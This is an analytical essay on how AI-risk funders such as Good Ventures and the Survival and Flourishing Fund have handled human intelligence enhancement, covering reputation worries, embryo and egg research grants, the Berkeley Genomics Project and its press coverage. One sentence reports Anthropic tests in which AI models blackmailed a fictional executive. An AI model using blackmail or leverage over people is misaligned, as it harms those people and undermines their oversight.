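He gave the fullest version in *Bandwidth Rules Everything Around Me* (2025), a podcast episode hosted by Elizabeth Van Nostrand and Timothy Telleen-Lawton. He says that Moskovitz became more concerned about his reputation around mid-2023 or early 2024, which tightly constrained what Open Philanthropy could fund. By his account, a project now had to be obviously safe for the donors' reputation, not just good and actually low-risk, because staff had too little contact with Good Ventures to argue for exceptions.

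If this is right, the policy would have excluded far more than the donors intended. Suppose Moskovitz and Tuna would have approved half of all doubtful-looking projects after a proper discussion, but staff could arrange such a discussion for only one project in ten. Then only 5% of those projects would get money. Enhancement would be among the worst affected, because it needs a long explanation before it looks safe.

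On the forum, Habryka had called the policy a blacklist. Lightcone worked on AI safety, which remained a Good Ventures priority, yet Open Philanthropy apparently could not fund it. He concluded that Good Ventures was ruling out particular methods, associations and conclusions, although it claimed to be reducing its number of causes. Moskovitz's remark about broad strokes was partly a reply to this. Habryka thanked him for it but still thought the announcement should have been clearer.

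Based on Habryka's account of how Open Philanthropy's staff felt, Moskovitz accepted that there was "empirically a chilling effect" from his decisions. He had not wanted one and said he would try to reduce it. Staff who expect a refusal may never write a proposal for enhancement work, which would leave no rejection for outsiders to find.

Open Philanthropy declined to record an episode in reply but sent a written response, which the hosts read out at the end of their own episode. Berger had already agreed on the forum that staff would face more constraints and that these would block a non-trivial share of their most valuable grants, though he would not go as far as Habryka, who called the change huge. Open Philanthropy also cautioned elsewhere that it turns down the vast majority of the projects it sees, for a wide variety of reasons. A rejected enhancement project would therefore not by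 itself be evidence of stigma.

Habryka also thinks the caution will backfire. He argues that thoughtful people admire a willingness to follow arguments to unpopular conclusions, and that this willingness attracted other wealthy donors, including Tallinn and the cryptocurrency entrepreneurs Vitalik Buterin and Jed McCaleb. Moskovitz doubted that these donors depended on Open Philanthropy's example, and thought a different approach could have built a much larger coalition. He had watched the movement become less appealing to other funders as it took on more unusual causes. Neither man had much evidence beyond the donors he knew.

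### Whether the motive was reputation

Much of the argument was about whether Moskovitz was simply protecting his image. The confusion began when Habryka guessed that Moskovitz and Tuna had strong opinions about anything that might harm their reputation, or that was "weird" in a way that might place more burdens on them. Moskovitz answered that this was basically right, although he thought the burdens fell on the movement too. Many readers took this as an admission that the cuts were about public relations. He then withdrew the comment, saying that everyone had misunderstood what he was agreeing with. He had read the words after "or" as referring to burdens other than harm to reputation.

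Habryka replied that he had meant those costs as well, but by then Moskovitz had said that he felt "incapable of being heard correctly" and would stop. Moskovitz later deleted his account, so some copies of the discussion show his comments as anonymous, along with those of some other people.

The same disagreement returned in the LessWrong discussion of *Bandwidth Rules Everything Around Me*. One commenter quoted several of Moskovitz's protests, including that "PR risk" was "an unnecessarily narrow mental frame", and said that the podcast made him look bad by oversimplifying his position. Habryka thought that Moskovitz had confirmed the main points and was uncomfortable with their implications. Another participant asked whether Moskovitz was just describing what a good reputation provides, such as political influence and freedom from having to defend himself.

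That last suggestion accounts for only some of his reasons. If Good Ventures could have made every grant in secret, Moskovitz would not have had to worry about political influence or the movement's reputation. But he would still have been paying for work he only half believed in, and for platforms for people he loathed. Anonymous donations or better publicity would therefore remove only some of his objections.

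One forum member argued that the main motive was moral. In this member's view, Moskovitz considers some of the rationalist community's views and actions racist and does not want to support them, even indirectly. The member suggested that people cite reputation to avoid an endless online argument about what counts as racism. The member admitted to knowing little of the background, and Moskovitz's own comments on the subject are vaguer. Still, this explanation fits his remarks about platforms and responsibility better than a concern for publicity does. It doesn't explain the cuts to shrimp welfare or digital minds, which have nothing to do with race.

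Donors could have either kind of objection to enhancement. A donor might have no moral problem with embryo selection but dread defending it, or might object to some of the people who promote it. Several of the best-known advocates had appeared at Manifest alongside the speakers who caused the dispute, so a donor who wanted no association with that group would have found enhancement hard to support even if he approved of the science.

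### Grants for lab-grown eggs and the genetics of education

Good Ventures had not always avoided this area. In July 2022 Open Philanthropy recommended $225,000 for a US National Academy of Sciences workshop on in vitro gametogenesis, the making of eggs or sperm from other cells in a laboratory. According to Open Philanthropy's *National Academy of Sciences — Gametogenesis Workshop*, participants would explore the scientific, ethical and regulatory implications. Open Philanthropy also paid for the laboratory work itself, whereas funding a discussion among experts is a fairly safe step.

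A month earlier, Open Philanthropy had recommended a much larger grant, $4 million over three years, to develop human eggs from ordinary body cells (*Oregon Health and Science University — Research on Oocyte Production*). OHSU (2022) explains that researchers put the nucleus of a skin cell into a donor egg, which then discards half of the skin cell's chromosomes, leaving a single set, as in a normal egg. They fertilise the egg with sperm, so the embryo gets chromosomes from both parents. Shoukhrat Mitalipov, one of the scientists, said that Open Philanthropy "saw the implications for fertility".

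In January 2024 it backed Katsuhiko Hayashi of Osaka University, who turns mouse stem cells into eggs and hopes to do the same with monkey and human cells. Good Ventures' *Osaka University — Reproductive Biology Research* gives the amount as both $250,000 and $2.5 million over five years. The larger figure is more plausible for a project of that length, and Open Philanthropy gives it too. The three grants together come to about $6.7 million.

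Hayashi's method would be more useful for enhancement because stem cells multiply and could in principle supply many eggs, whereas the Oregon technique uses up a donor egg on each attempt. Even with a score that explains 14% of the variation in IQ, choosing among a hundred embryos instead of five would raise the expected gain from about 4.6 points to about 10. Having many eggs would also suit the repeated rounds of selection that advocates have in mind. However, enhancement was not the stated purpose of any of these grants, and infertility is a good enough reason to fund them.

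Open Philanthropy also supported research on genetic prediction. In April 2016 it began funding the Social Science Genetic Association Consortium, which ran the large genetic studies of education. Open Philanthropy's *University of Southern California — Genomic Research Methods* records two grants totalling $1,738,500. Open Philanthropy expected better statistical tools to make many kinds of medical genetics cheaper, and freely available polygenic scores to make it easier to test whether programmes to improve education work.

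More money followed, including $1.5 million through a Swedish research institute and $2.25 million through the University of Southern California. Berger investigated both grants. Good Ventures' *University of California, Los Angeles — Social Science Genetic Association Consortium (2020)* records another $2.25 million, which may be the same money moved to another university. About a fifth of it was for bioethics and public discussion. Open Philanthropy repeatedly praised the consortium's careful public communication and noted that the group had received much less money than similar ones in psychiatric genetics. Open Philanthropy evidently knew the subject was sensitive and thought the researchers were handling it well.

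The funding then stopped. Good Ventures' *University of California, Los Angeles* page for January 2024 describes $1.5 million for the consortium as an "exit grant" to cover its operations, and Open Philanthropy's *New York University Social Science Genetic Association Consortium 2023* describes another $1 million the same way. Counting the two $2.25 million grants only once, the total is just under $8 million.

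Neither exit grant came with an explanation. The timing fits Habryka's account, since he thinks the donors' concern about reputation had set in by early 2024, five months before the public announcement. But the consortium had already studied three million people, and a funder could reasonably have decided that it no longer needed help. In the same month as the exit grant to Los Angeles, Good Ventures also made a five-year commitment to Hayashi's work on growing human eggs, so it probably wasn't avoiding everything that critics might connect with designer babies. More likely, it was comfortable with controversial biology that had an ordinary medical purpose, at least when it already knew the scientist. Open Philanthropy had first supported Hayashi's work in 2019.

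### What has changed since 2024

Good Ventures has since reversed some of its decisions. On 1 October 2025 Open Philanthropy announced on the forum that Good Ventures was again open to funding work on digital minds. It would also consider more right-of-centre AI policy and a couple of smaller areas, such as research on the long-run future, case by case. Open Philanthropy did not think this was a huge change, because it was increasingly working with other donors. It did not mention genetics, intelligence enhancement or the rationalists in the update.

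The return to digital minds is encouraging for advocates of enhancement, because Moskovitz had used that field to illustrate the harm to the movement's reputation. He evidently did not think the harm ruled it out forever. The comparison is limited, though, because digital minds may sound odd to outsiders but have no history like that of eugenics, in whose name governments sterilised people.

Other donors might fund causes that Good Ventures won't. Open Philanthropy's newsletter *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025* (2025) describes the organization's first major partnership with outside funders, a fund of more than $100 million to reduce lead exposure. Lead damages children's developing brains and lowers their IQ, so the fund should protect the intelligence of many children. Few people would call this enhancement, because it prevents an injury, and it lacks the associations that make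 embryo selection awkward.

It is less clear that a new donor could use Open Philanthropy to support something Moskovitz disliked. Moskovitz said he would welcome this and was even willing to leave the board. Habryka was sceptical, because he expected staff to keep taking Moskovitz's interests into account whoever was paying. He advised any large new donor to set up a separate organisation. In *Austin and Oli on funding and incubating projects*, Habryka told Chen that he had also been working on a better platform for distributing AI-safety money.

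More donors would not necessarily mean less embarrassment for Good Ventures. One forum member observed that other funders might be less careful about the movement's image, and that journalists still described Lighthaven as an effective altruism venue even though Open Philanthropy had stopped funding it. Moskovitz replied that spreading the responsibility reduces some of the risks, some of the time. If another AI-risk donor backs enhancement, as Tallinn has through the Survival and Flourishing Fund, Good Ventures may still suffer some reputational harm by association.

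Coefficient Giving does not appear to have published a position on intelligence enhancement. In the October 2025 update, it said it wanted to hear about promising opportunities "whether or not they are a fit for Good Ventures", which could in principle include enhancement. But Good Ventures has not publicly withdrawn its default against new causes.

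## The Berkeley Genomics Project and its press coverage, 2025 to 2026

The largest AI-risk funders said little about enhancement, but Benson-Tilsen promoted it under his own name and gave the danger from AI as his reason. He founded the Berkeley Genomics Project in late 2024, and within about eighteen months the Wall Street Journal, Undark and Mother Jones had all written about it. The project is small and an imperfect test, but it gives some idea of what happens when someone from AI safety openly backs enhancement.

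### What the project does and who pays for it

The project does no laboratory work. Benson-Tilsen publishes articles on how the technology might develop and how society should handle it, and his co-founder, Rachel Reid, runs events. They also want to help scientists, companies and investors find one another, and to work out ethical guidelines with policymakers.

Benson-Tilsen appealed for donations on Manifund, a website where people fund charitable projects, under the title *accelerating strong human germline genomic engineering to make lots of geniuses*. He wrote openly that the overriding goal was to reduce existential risk. At the time he had raised nothing and was living on his savings. He wrote that a minimal donation would keep him in his apartment for another month, while full funding would cover up to two years' salary, research contractors and events. If the project failed, he expected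 that probably nothing much would happen, though there might be "some mean news articles".

Austin Chen, the Manifest organiser, approved the appeal as compatible with Manifund's charitable mission. Rafe Kennedy, the donor who explained his reasons most fully, gave $7,000. He thought that if the technology worked and AI took long enough to arrive, smarter humans might halve the existential risk. But he also thought most people in the field would want to create children only slightly smarter than anyone who had ever lived, and he feared that von Neumann himself might have worked on making AI more capable. He also worried that nobody could check whether such a child would be unusually cruel or domineering, because genetic predictions of personality are poor.

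Kennedy was also unsure about the ethics, but he did not mention reputation. That is weak evidence about whether a foundation would worry about its reputation, because a private individual giving $7,000 has much less to lose than a foundation with hundreds of grantees.

After about a year, Benson-Tilsen reported that donors had covered the minimum the project needed to continue. He also told supporters who did not want their donations to appear on Manifund that they could give another way. The public list is therefore a poor guide to who supports the project, and some donors may care about being seen to support it.

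### The June 2025 meeting at Lighthaven

About 100 people attended the project's main event, the Reproductive Frontiers Summit, held at Lighthaven over three days in June 2025. Its subjects ranged from embryo editing to the experiences of exceptionally gifted children. The Harvard geneticist George Church spoke by video. Stephen Hsu, who had lost his university post in the dispute described earlier, told the audience that future historians would highlight the meeting when they studied "the moment in time when humans seized control of their own evolution".

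Max Berry, a biologist who co-founded the company Nucleostream, gave the talk that critics would find most useful. He claimed on one slide that germline modification is only for enhancement. He argued that editing would add almost nothing because couples can already screen their embryos for serious single-gene diseases. Undark cites a 2019 analysis that supports him on the numbers. The analysis covered 19 single-gene disorders and estimated that fewer than a dozen American births a year involve couples who are practically certain to pass the disease to every embryo.

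Fyodor Urnov, a gene-editing scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, agrees with Berry about the companies' purpose but condemns it. He told Mother Jones that they deceive the public when they talk about genetic disease, because their only real aim is "baby improvement". A cautious funder would find it hard to support embryo editing as disease prevention and avoid the word "enhancement" when both an enthusiast and a critic say that prevention is not the aim. Embryo selection is easier to defend as disease prevention, since many parents use it for that purpose.

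Berry also suggested implanting edited embryos abroad, which he thought could happen within 12 to 24 months with enough money. A month earlier, three professional societies for gene and cell therapy had estimated that understanding the risks would take much more than a decade. Berry showed a Pew survey of 20 countries in which majorities in every country approved of editing a baby's genes to treat a serious disease. However, the same survey found that majorities in 16 of them regarded research on gene editing as a misuse of technology.

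### What the journalists connected

In August 2025 the Wall Street Journal published Zusha Elinson's "Inside Silicon Valley's Growing Obsession with Having Smarter Babies". Hsu, a speaker at the project's own summit, told Elinson that some customers for embryo screening were "committed to a long-term eugenics program where they create smarter humans", who would then make AI safe. The remark linked eugenics to AI safety more directly than any critic had. Hsu may have meant "eugenics" neutrally, as some defenders of enhancement do, but few newspaper readers would take it that way.

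Hsu was describing parents, and did not say that AI-safety organisations had such a programme. Others who repeated the story partly kept this distinction. The Daily Beast's *Silicon Valley Parents Are Spending $50,000 to Screen Embryos for IQ* attributed the hope to technology executives who wanted their children to regulate the AI their own industry was building. *The “Smarter” Babies of Silicon Valley*, on Howard Gardner's website, suggested that parents might talk of saving the world from AI to justify themselves. Treating fear of AI as an excuse in this way is a milder kind of damage. The Washington Stand's *The New Allure of Positive Eugenics* (2025), a conservative commentary, criticised the project by name. Neither it nor the Daily Beast article attacked AI safety or identified anyone who had funded the project.

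Ashley Smart's April 2026 article for Undark made the most direct connection with race science. Several participants told Smart that Cremieux, whose blog promotes race science, had attended the summit. Benson-Tilsen could neither confirm nor deny this, because the organisers had asked people not to identify speakers or other participants, a common rule for private meetings. A photograph of the summit that Hsu posted on X had two people's faces blacked out.

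Smart explained that Lighthaven is a base for the rationalists and that LessWrong is particularly interested in the danger from AI. The article therefore showed readers that a race-science blogger, embryo-editing companies and people worried about AI had met in the same place. But Smart did not argue that this made the worry about AI less credible, and most of the article is about the safety and regulation of embryo editing. Smart named no funder of the project, and quoted a fertility specialist at Oregon Health & Science University without mentioning Open Philanthropy's grant for research there on making eggs. A reporter looking for a link between AI-safety money and designer babies could have found that grant fairly easily.

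Abby Vesoulis's article for Mother Jones, published that spring in a package about AI's "overlords", was the most hostile to wealthy donors. It began with Benson-Tilsen and described MIRI as "Peter Thiel–funded". Thiel, the PayPal co-founder and investor, supported MIRI in its early years but has since become a prominent critic of AI-safety campaigners. Vesoulis wrote that the idea of "superbabies" to stop a dangerous AI was attracting the same billionaires who had paid for the AI boom. She named Thiel, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, Vitalik Buterin, Brian Armstrong of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, and OpenAI's Sam Altman and his husband as backers of genetic companies.

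There is little evidence of their motives. Armstrong and Altman invested in Preventive, a company that says it wants to prevent disease, and investors have obvious commercial reasons to back fertility technology. The article also doesn't show that any of these people gave to the Berkeley Genomics Project. But Longreads (2026), in recommending the article, said that some of the investors dreamed of engineering children who could outsmart the machines they were building. This attributed Benson-Tilsen's reason for enhancement to people in the AI industry.

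Vesoulis took the danger from AI seriously and did not attack AI safety. The article cites tests by the AI company Anthropic in which models blackmailed a fictional executive. Vesoulis objects that rich people are selling a remedy for a danger they helped create. This criticism is awkward for a funder like Good Ventures, whose money comes from the technology industry, whether or not it supports enhancement.

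Neither Undark nor Mother Jones mentioned Moskovitz, Tallinn or Coefficient Giving. Buterin has also given to AI safety, but Vesoulis presented him as heavily invested in AI. This should reassure other AI-risk funders only a little, because journalists had little reason to connect the largest ones with a project they were not known to have supported. They did name Buterin, who had put money into the field.

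### How Benson-Tilsen distinguishes his aims from eugenics

*Genomic emancipation contra eugenics* (Benson-Tilsen, 2026) argues that eugenicists shared what it calls the "Eugenical Maxim". They believed that some traits are good and others bad for children to be born with, that these traits matter enormously when added up across a whole population, and that "we" should therefore use whatever tools exist to spread the good ones. On this view, most of the harm comes from the last step, in which one group decides for everybody. Benson-Tilsen does not rely on the usual defence that eugenics was wrong because it was coercive. He points out that a government could pay light-skinned people to have more children, which would be objectionable even though nobody was forced.

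He admits to having opinions about which traits are good, and he counts intelligence among them, but he denies that such opinions justify imposing the traits on anyone. He compares this to speech. If people decided that society must make everybody say good things and not bad ones, they would soon need a Ministry of Truth, but one can reject that ministry and still think some statements are better than others.

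He proposes replacing the maxim with "genomic emancipation", in which parents choose for their own children. The state could give every couple a voucher for genetic services, but not a voucher that only covers avoiding having an autistic child. Clinics would keep parents' choices private. They would also offer traits separately, because a clinic that sells only a single "health index" has already made most of the choices. He is less consistent about groups. He suggests that the Deaf community might vote on whether parents may deliberately have a deaf child, and acknowledges that this conflicts with parental liberty.

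This is a more careful account of what was wrong with eugenics than most defenders of enhancement offer, and it rules out schemes like Muller's plan for mass insemination. But the argument from AI risk looks rather like the maxim. Its proponents identify a good trait, say that humanity urgently needs more of it, and conclude that somebody should develop the tools to supply it. Benson-Tilsen promises "lots of geniuses" for humanity's sake in his appeal for donations, although in his essay he warns against goals that people pursue on behalf of the collective.

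His answer is to keep his own worry about AI separate from what he asks of society, which is the "motivational firewall" from the discussion of *New cause area*. He intends to be open about both. The project's aims must make sense even to somebody who thinks AI is harmless, and he wants to be held to them. He sums this up as "reprogenetics for its own sake, for the sake of X-risk reduction".

This position is coherent. A doctor who took up medicine to please a parent still owes patients treatment that serves their own interests. The firewall would matter most if parents used the technology mainly to avoid disease and showed little interest in IQ. The project would then have failed by its own standard, and Benson-Tilsen would have to accept that without trying to change the parents' minds. He seems sincere in saying he would. A donor who paid for the project solely because of AI might be less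 willing to accept the parents' choices.

Haste is a harder problem. Anyone who believes that AI could destroy humanity within a few decades has a strong reason to want the technology soon, and might accept more risk to the first children than their parents would if they understood the risk. The firewall, which protects parents from being told to breed for humanity, does not obviously protect children from a rushed schedule. Benson-Tilsen wants the technology to be safe, and nothing suggests that he endorses Berry's timetable, but his case for funding depends on developing the technology sooner.

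### Whether good intentions can govern later use

Benson-Tilsen's own essay strengthens the EA Forum reader's objection that developers have little say over how their tools are later used. Benson-Tilsen concedes that better tools would give authoritarian governments more reason to impose them, and that widespread use would teach people that genes matter a great deal, which some would take as support for racist policies.

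He replies that he wants a liberal democracy to develop the technology first, to set a good example for other countries. He would oppose work on a genetic score for obedience. He also notes that dictatorships could already force couples to use IVF and embryo testing, but as far as he knows they do not. This is only mildly reassuring, because today's tests offer a dictator very little, and he accepts that the incentive would grow.

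Other critics worry more about concentrated private power. Vesoulis asked him what would stop billionaire investors from hijacking the technology, and after a long pause he said it was an interesting question that he hadn't "thought that much about". He had thought about it a little more than that suggests, since his essay proposes antitrust rules and asks scientists to publish openly and license their inventions. Open science would make a monopoly harder to build, but it would also make the methods easier for a hostile government to copy, and no arrangement seems to guard fully against both risks.

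The most likely misuse may come from parents' own choices rather than from a government or a monopolist. Ben Hurlbut, who studies science and society at Arizona State University, told Smart that he expected many parents to use the technology reluctantly. For instance, a parent who has suffered racial discrimination might abhor the idea of lightening a future child's skin but feel obliged to do it. Benson-Tilsen worries about the same case and advises such parents to consider taking a stand against prejudice, but this puts the burden on those with the least power to change anything. He also asks parents not to make their sons 6 feet 8 inches tall, since nobody gains if everyone does it. Because he wants the state to stay out of nearly all such choices, he can rely on little except persuasion and social disapproval to prevent either outcome.

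The objection is strong against the claim that a good philosophy will keep the technology safe, but it is a weaker reason to refuse a particular grant. Investors have already put $30 million into Preventive, so companies may develop embryo editing whatever philanthropists do. If so, a grant would add little danger, but also little benefit unless it paid for work that companies neglect. That work might include ethical rules and safety research, which are also the easiest parts of the field to defend in public.

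### Whether the association is real

Journalists had grounds for making the connection with race science. If Smart's sources are right, a well-known promoter of race science attended the summit, and Hsu himself chose the phrase "eugenics program". A funder who feared that funding enhancement would involve such people was right about this event.

The association is still looser than a headline might suggest. Cremieux was one of about 100 people at the summit, and it is unclear whether anyone invited him. Church and several working biologists also took part. Benson-Tilsen's case for enhancement does not depend on differences between races, and the summit's published programme of embryo editing and IVF would have made sense without any attendees interested in those differences.

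Supporters of enhancement can argue that when respectable institutions stay away out of caution, the field is left to less reputable people. Hurlbut sees scientists becoming less willing to discuss heritable editing at all. Federal law bars public money for research on embryo editing, so private investors decide its direction. The Broad Institute, which licenses several of the main editing tools, forbids licensees to use them for human germline modification. People who want to discuss the subject may therefore end up at Lighthaven. Much the same probably happened when respectable donors left research on race and intelligence to the Pioneer Fund.

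This can explain only part of what happened. If 30 more cautious academics had come, one race-science blogger would have been one of 130 attendees instead of one of 100, and Smart could have written almost the same paragraph. Respectable institutions could have made more difference by changing the rules. A foundation that paid for the summit could have insisted on a public list of speakers or on turning certain people away, and the organisers would have had good reason to agree.

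The organisers could also have done this without a foundation. They held the summit at Lighthaven a year after The Guardian's article about the venue, so they had reason to expect questions about the guests. Chen invited provocative guests to Manifest even though plenty of respectable ones were available. The rationalists' preference for open debate probably matters at least as much as the absence of cautious institutions.

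### What the publicity cost

No donor, speaker, partner or venue appears to have publicly left the project because of the coverage. Benson-Tilsen seems to have considered some of it helpful, since his September 2025 update for donors listed the Wall Street Journal article among the project's activities since March. He later advertised for staff, and by spring 2026 the project was selling tickets for a second summit in Berkeley that June. He also became a grant recommender for the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2026 enhancement round, so at least one AI-risk funder did not consider him too controversial to work with.

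MIRI and Lightcone do not seem to have suffered either, although any effect would be hard to isolate because both were already controversial for other reasons. Lightcone had also lost access to Good Ventures' money before the project existed.

The comparison between the two companies is slightly more worrying. Preventive, which says it is interested only in disease, raised its $30 million. Bootstrap Bio, whose founders had argued since 2023 that humanity needed smarter people to control AI, closed for lack of money. Stigma may have contributed, but investors may also have doubted that anyone could edit a trait as complicated as intelligence, and prosecutors had indicted Bootstrap Bio's former chief science officer in an unrelated criminal case. Two companies are far too few to show whether stigma made the difference.

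All this evidence also comes from people who had little to lose. Benson-Tilsen had no institutional donors to alienate when he began, and those who joined him knew what he was proposing. A foundation that funds universities, health charities and campaigns for AI regulation has many partners who never agreed to risk being associated with enhancement. The project's experience suggests that somebody can argue openly for enhancement and keep working in the AI-safety community, but it can't show how those partners would have reacted if a large foundation had paid for the summit.

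## The Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2026 enhancement round

In 2026 the Survival and Flourishing Fund, an AI-risk funder, openly invited applications for money to make humans smarter. The grant round, called Human Self-Enhancement and Empowerment, has an estimated $2–4 million from Jaan Tallinn. It is the clearest counterexample to the claim that AI-risk funders avoid enhancement. The fund expected to publish the results by the end of November but does not appear to have done so by early December, so outsiders can't yet tell who will get the money or how much of it will go to genetics.

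### What the fund asked for

The enhancement round was one of three themed rounds of the same size, with the other two for climate change and animal welfare. The main round, of $14–28 million, was mostly for work on AI. Charities and companies could apply for enhancement money until 8 July, and the fund expects to pay the winners by the end of March 2027. By default, winners must release their inventions openly. This partly addresses the worry that billionaires could monopolise the technology, but it may put off companies that need patents to attract investors.

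The estimate is only a rough guide, since the 2026 main round came to $63.64 million, more than twice the top of its estimated range. If the enhancement round stays within its range, it will equal about 4–8% of the $51 million in grants that Tallinn funded in 2024 (Tallinn, 2025, *jaan tallinn's 2024 philanthropy overview*). That is a real commitment for a new cause, but it is at most 2% of the $200 million that the more optimistic contributor to Benson-Tilsen's discussion thought the techniques might cost.

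The announcement begins by listing clothing, wheels, antibiotics, paper and eyeglasses, all of which let people enhance their own bodies and minds. It warns that AI "could entirely replace the human species" and argues that enhancement, especially of intelligence, would help people "keep pace with AI, both economically and ecologically". It does not mention genes, embryos or IQ. The fund wanted technical research and philosophical work on how people should use the technology.

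The fund wants humans to keep up with machines that may still be improving, whereas Yudkowsky and Soares want smarter people to solve alignment while AI development is halted. Keeping up looks harder, at least by genetic means. A child born from an embryo chosen in 2026 would reach adulthood in about 2045, and AI would have to improve very slowly for that to be soon enough. A drug or device could help sooner if an effective one were found.

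Tallinn's published priorities have mostly concerned restraints on AI, such as certifying large data centres and building a global off-switch. The Survival and Flourishing Fund treats its donors' priorities as a guide, but lets the people who assess applications support other work. Tallinn also makes grants through a smaller group, described in the fund's *Initiative Committee*, in which he, two advisers and a few anonymous voters choose recipients without taking applications. Most of the group's listed grants for 2024 went to work on AI, and none went to reproductive technology. Tallinn seems to be adding enhancement to his giving rather than moving away from AI.

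### How one enthusiast can carry a grant

The fund relies on outside assessors, whom it calls recommenders. According to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025), each recommender estimates how much good each extra dollar given to each applicant would do, and revises the estimates after talking to the others. Tallinn, the funder, separately sets how much he values deferring to each recommender. Software simulates many ways of delegating the money, and Tallinn can adjust the final amounts.

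The process is designed to favour projects that at least one recommender is excited about. In a much simplified version, suppose three recommenders control $1 million each. One wants to give $600,000 to a company that makes eggs from stem cells, and the other two want to give it nothing. A majority vote would reject the company, and averaging the three amounts would give it $200,000, but under this process the enthusiast could give it the full $600,000 from their own share. A controversial cause should do much better here than at a foundation where every senior person has to be comfortable with a grant.

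Before recommenders evaluate an application, the applicant normally needs a "speculation grant", an early award from one of a group of trusted people chosen by Tallinn or the fund's advisers. Recommenders can see applications without one but do not have to evaluate them. More than 95% of the applications they evaluated in past rounds had a speculation grant, but this is not the share of applicants who succeed.

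The fund used this process in 2025 for a grant to Ovelle Bio, whose work is close to enhancement. Ovelle is trying to make human eggs from stem cells, which could eventually give parents many more embryos to choose from. In an interview with the Nucleate podcast, its scientific co-founder, Merrick Smela, and his colleague Travis Potter presented the aim as treating infertility. The fund recommended $667,000 in general support, including a $305,000 speculation grant. Recommenders on the main track accounted for $559,000. Those on the specialised freedom and fairness tracks recommended nothing, and the remaining $108,000 came from a simulated recommender that averages everyone's views.

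At least two recommenders publicly disowned the grant to Ovelle, and no other grant on the 2025 list met with as much opposition. The fund did not say who they were or why they objected. They could equally have worried about designer babies, doubted the science or disliked giving charitable money to a company. Soares was one of the six main-track recommenders, but nothing published shows whether he supported the grant.

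Ovelle's grant is about a tenth of what Open Philanthropy, which advises the more cautious funder, had recommended for lab-grown eggs by early 2024. The 2026 main round seems to include no grants for reproductive technology, so any applicants in that field may have gone to the enhancement round.

### What Benson-Tilsen wants to support

Benson-Tilsen, one of several recommenders for the enhancement round, describes what he would like to fund in *SFF’s HSEE grant round; human intelligence amplification projects I’d like to see* (2026). He stresses that these are his own opinions and that he cannot promise anyone a grant. He is mainly interested in methods that would let people become "geniuses or world-class geniuses if they so choose". He is much less interested in methods that offer small gains, unless they are fairly likely to work.

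He sees two broad ways to get there. Scientists could work out how the brain produces intelligence and engineer some support for it, or they could copy nature by finding the genetic variants that go with high ability. He prefers the second, which mostly means reprogenetics, partly because it would also reduce disease. But it can only help future children, and researchers would find it harder to test and improve.

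The genetic projects on Benson-Tilsen's list include growing stem cells, moving individual chromosomes between cells, improving statistical genetics and handling cells in tiny droplets of liquid. Many of these would be useful to scientists with no interest in intelligence. A laboratory could accept such a grant without endorsing enhancement, and a newspaper would find it hard to make the work sound sinister. Staff might still object if they learned why he wanted to fund it, but he has at least stated his reasons in public.

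He is more doubtful about the other routes. He considers emulating a brain on a computer too dangerous. He does not know how to speed up work on brain implants, though he would like someone to study whether they could raise intelligence at all. Delivering the editing tools to the cells is a problem for gene editing in adult brains, and the edits might come too late to change much. He would need a very strong case to support brain stimulation or software. If his views prevailed, most of the money would go to genetics, but the other recommenders may disagree.

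He would also consider projects on governance, fraud, access and public opinion. He suggests, for example, asking potential funders what would have to change before they gave much more. Their answers would be better evidence about their reluctance than anyone has now. He argues that developing the technology without working through its implications with scientists, regulators and interest groups would be a "defection against society / humanity". He thinks such a project would also lose talent, money and regulators' goodwill, and would probably fail. He accepts that public opposition would slow the field, and that it plausibly should.

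### How the design may limit association costs

The fund says it introduced themed rounds to support a wider range of organisations and causes, including some that had not done well in its earlier rounds, and to choose recommenders who knew each subject. It does not mention reputation, but several features of the round could limit reputational harm by association, whether or not anyone intended that.

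Holding a separate round for enhancement protects other recommenders from being associated with its grants. In 2025 Ovelle appeared on the same list as university AI centres and policy groups, so recommenders who disliked the grant had to disown it or be associated with it. In 2026 only the enhancement round's recommenders review its applications. But this was probably not the main reason for the separation. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF Grant & Application Announcements* records a separate 2024 round, which paid out $4.1 million, for computer hardware that could help enforce rules on AI. That subject carried no comparable stigma, and neither does climate change, which also has its own round. The need for expertise explains all of these rounds well enough.

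The wording may help more. "Self-enhancement" suggests an adult making a free choice, which is far from forced sterilisation, and few people object to enhancements such as eyeglasses. But the phrase fits reprogenetics badly, because parents who choose an embryo affect their child's abilities rather than their own. If most of the grants are for eggs and embryos, critics could reasonably call the title a euphemism, as they could with Muller's "germinal choice". The fund is much franker about AI, and its announcement makes clear that it regards enhancement as a response to the danger.

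The announcement names no particular route to enhancement, so the fund can support several. A list of grants that included brain research, ethics and cell biology would be harder to attack than a list of embryo companies. This benefit is also an inference, and it depends on the round's results, which are still to come.

Tallinn's independence probably matters most. He is spending his own money, and no larger donor can overrule him, whereas staff at Open Philanthropy had to consider what Good Ventures would tolerate. He also seems not to fear embarrassment much, since he let the fund advertise for applicants under his name when he could have supported enhancement more quietly through the Initiative Committee.

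Tallinn is no longer the fund's only large donor, however. The fund lists Dustin Moskovitz personally, rather than Good Ventures, as a second source for many of the main round's grants. The published amounts add up to about $34 million from Tallinn, including money that depends on matching donations, and $29 million from Moskovitz. Moskovitz's largest grant, about $3 million, was to Lightcone, which Good Ventures had stopped funding two years earlier. He may have changed his mind about the rationalists, or he may find such grants easier to accept when other people recommend them.

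The separation between the rounds is useful because the announcement names only Tallinn as the funder of the enhancement round, so Moskovitz could truthfully say that none of his money was for it. A hostile journalist could still write that both men give through a fund that pays for enhancement. The journalist could also link enhancement to the main round's recipients, which include the AI evaluators METR and Apollo Research. Any harm to them would be spillover from the fund's decision to support enhancement, in which they had no say.

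### The reaction so far

No newspaper or magazine appears to have covered the enhancement round, even though Undark published its critical article on the Berkeley summit while the fund was taking applications. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten and was helping to assess the main round, mentioned the enhancement round in April without praising or criticising it. *Jaan Tallinn*, a page in an online index to the blog, quotes the remark.

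The comments on Benson-Tilsen's post were mostly about what might work. One reader asked whether AI tools would count as enhancement and whether biological methods could arrive in time. Benson-Tilsen answered that tools would have to meet a high standard. He also said that he hoped for a pause in AI development and doubted confident predictions that advanced AI was close. Nobody brought up race or eugenics, although people on the same forum had argued about both when he proposed enhancement as a cause in March.

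Another reader offered to collaborate on ideas that included brain surgery and breeding more intelligent animals. Benson-Tilsen replied that if the breeding succeeded, it would mean "horribly unethical" experiments on intelligent creatures. The reader also thought that some ideas needed protection "before they are exposed to the horrors of politics". An open call will attract some proposals like these, and a funder has to reject them reliably because a single bad grant could dominate press coverage of the round.

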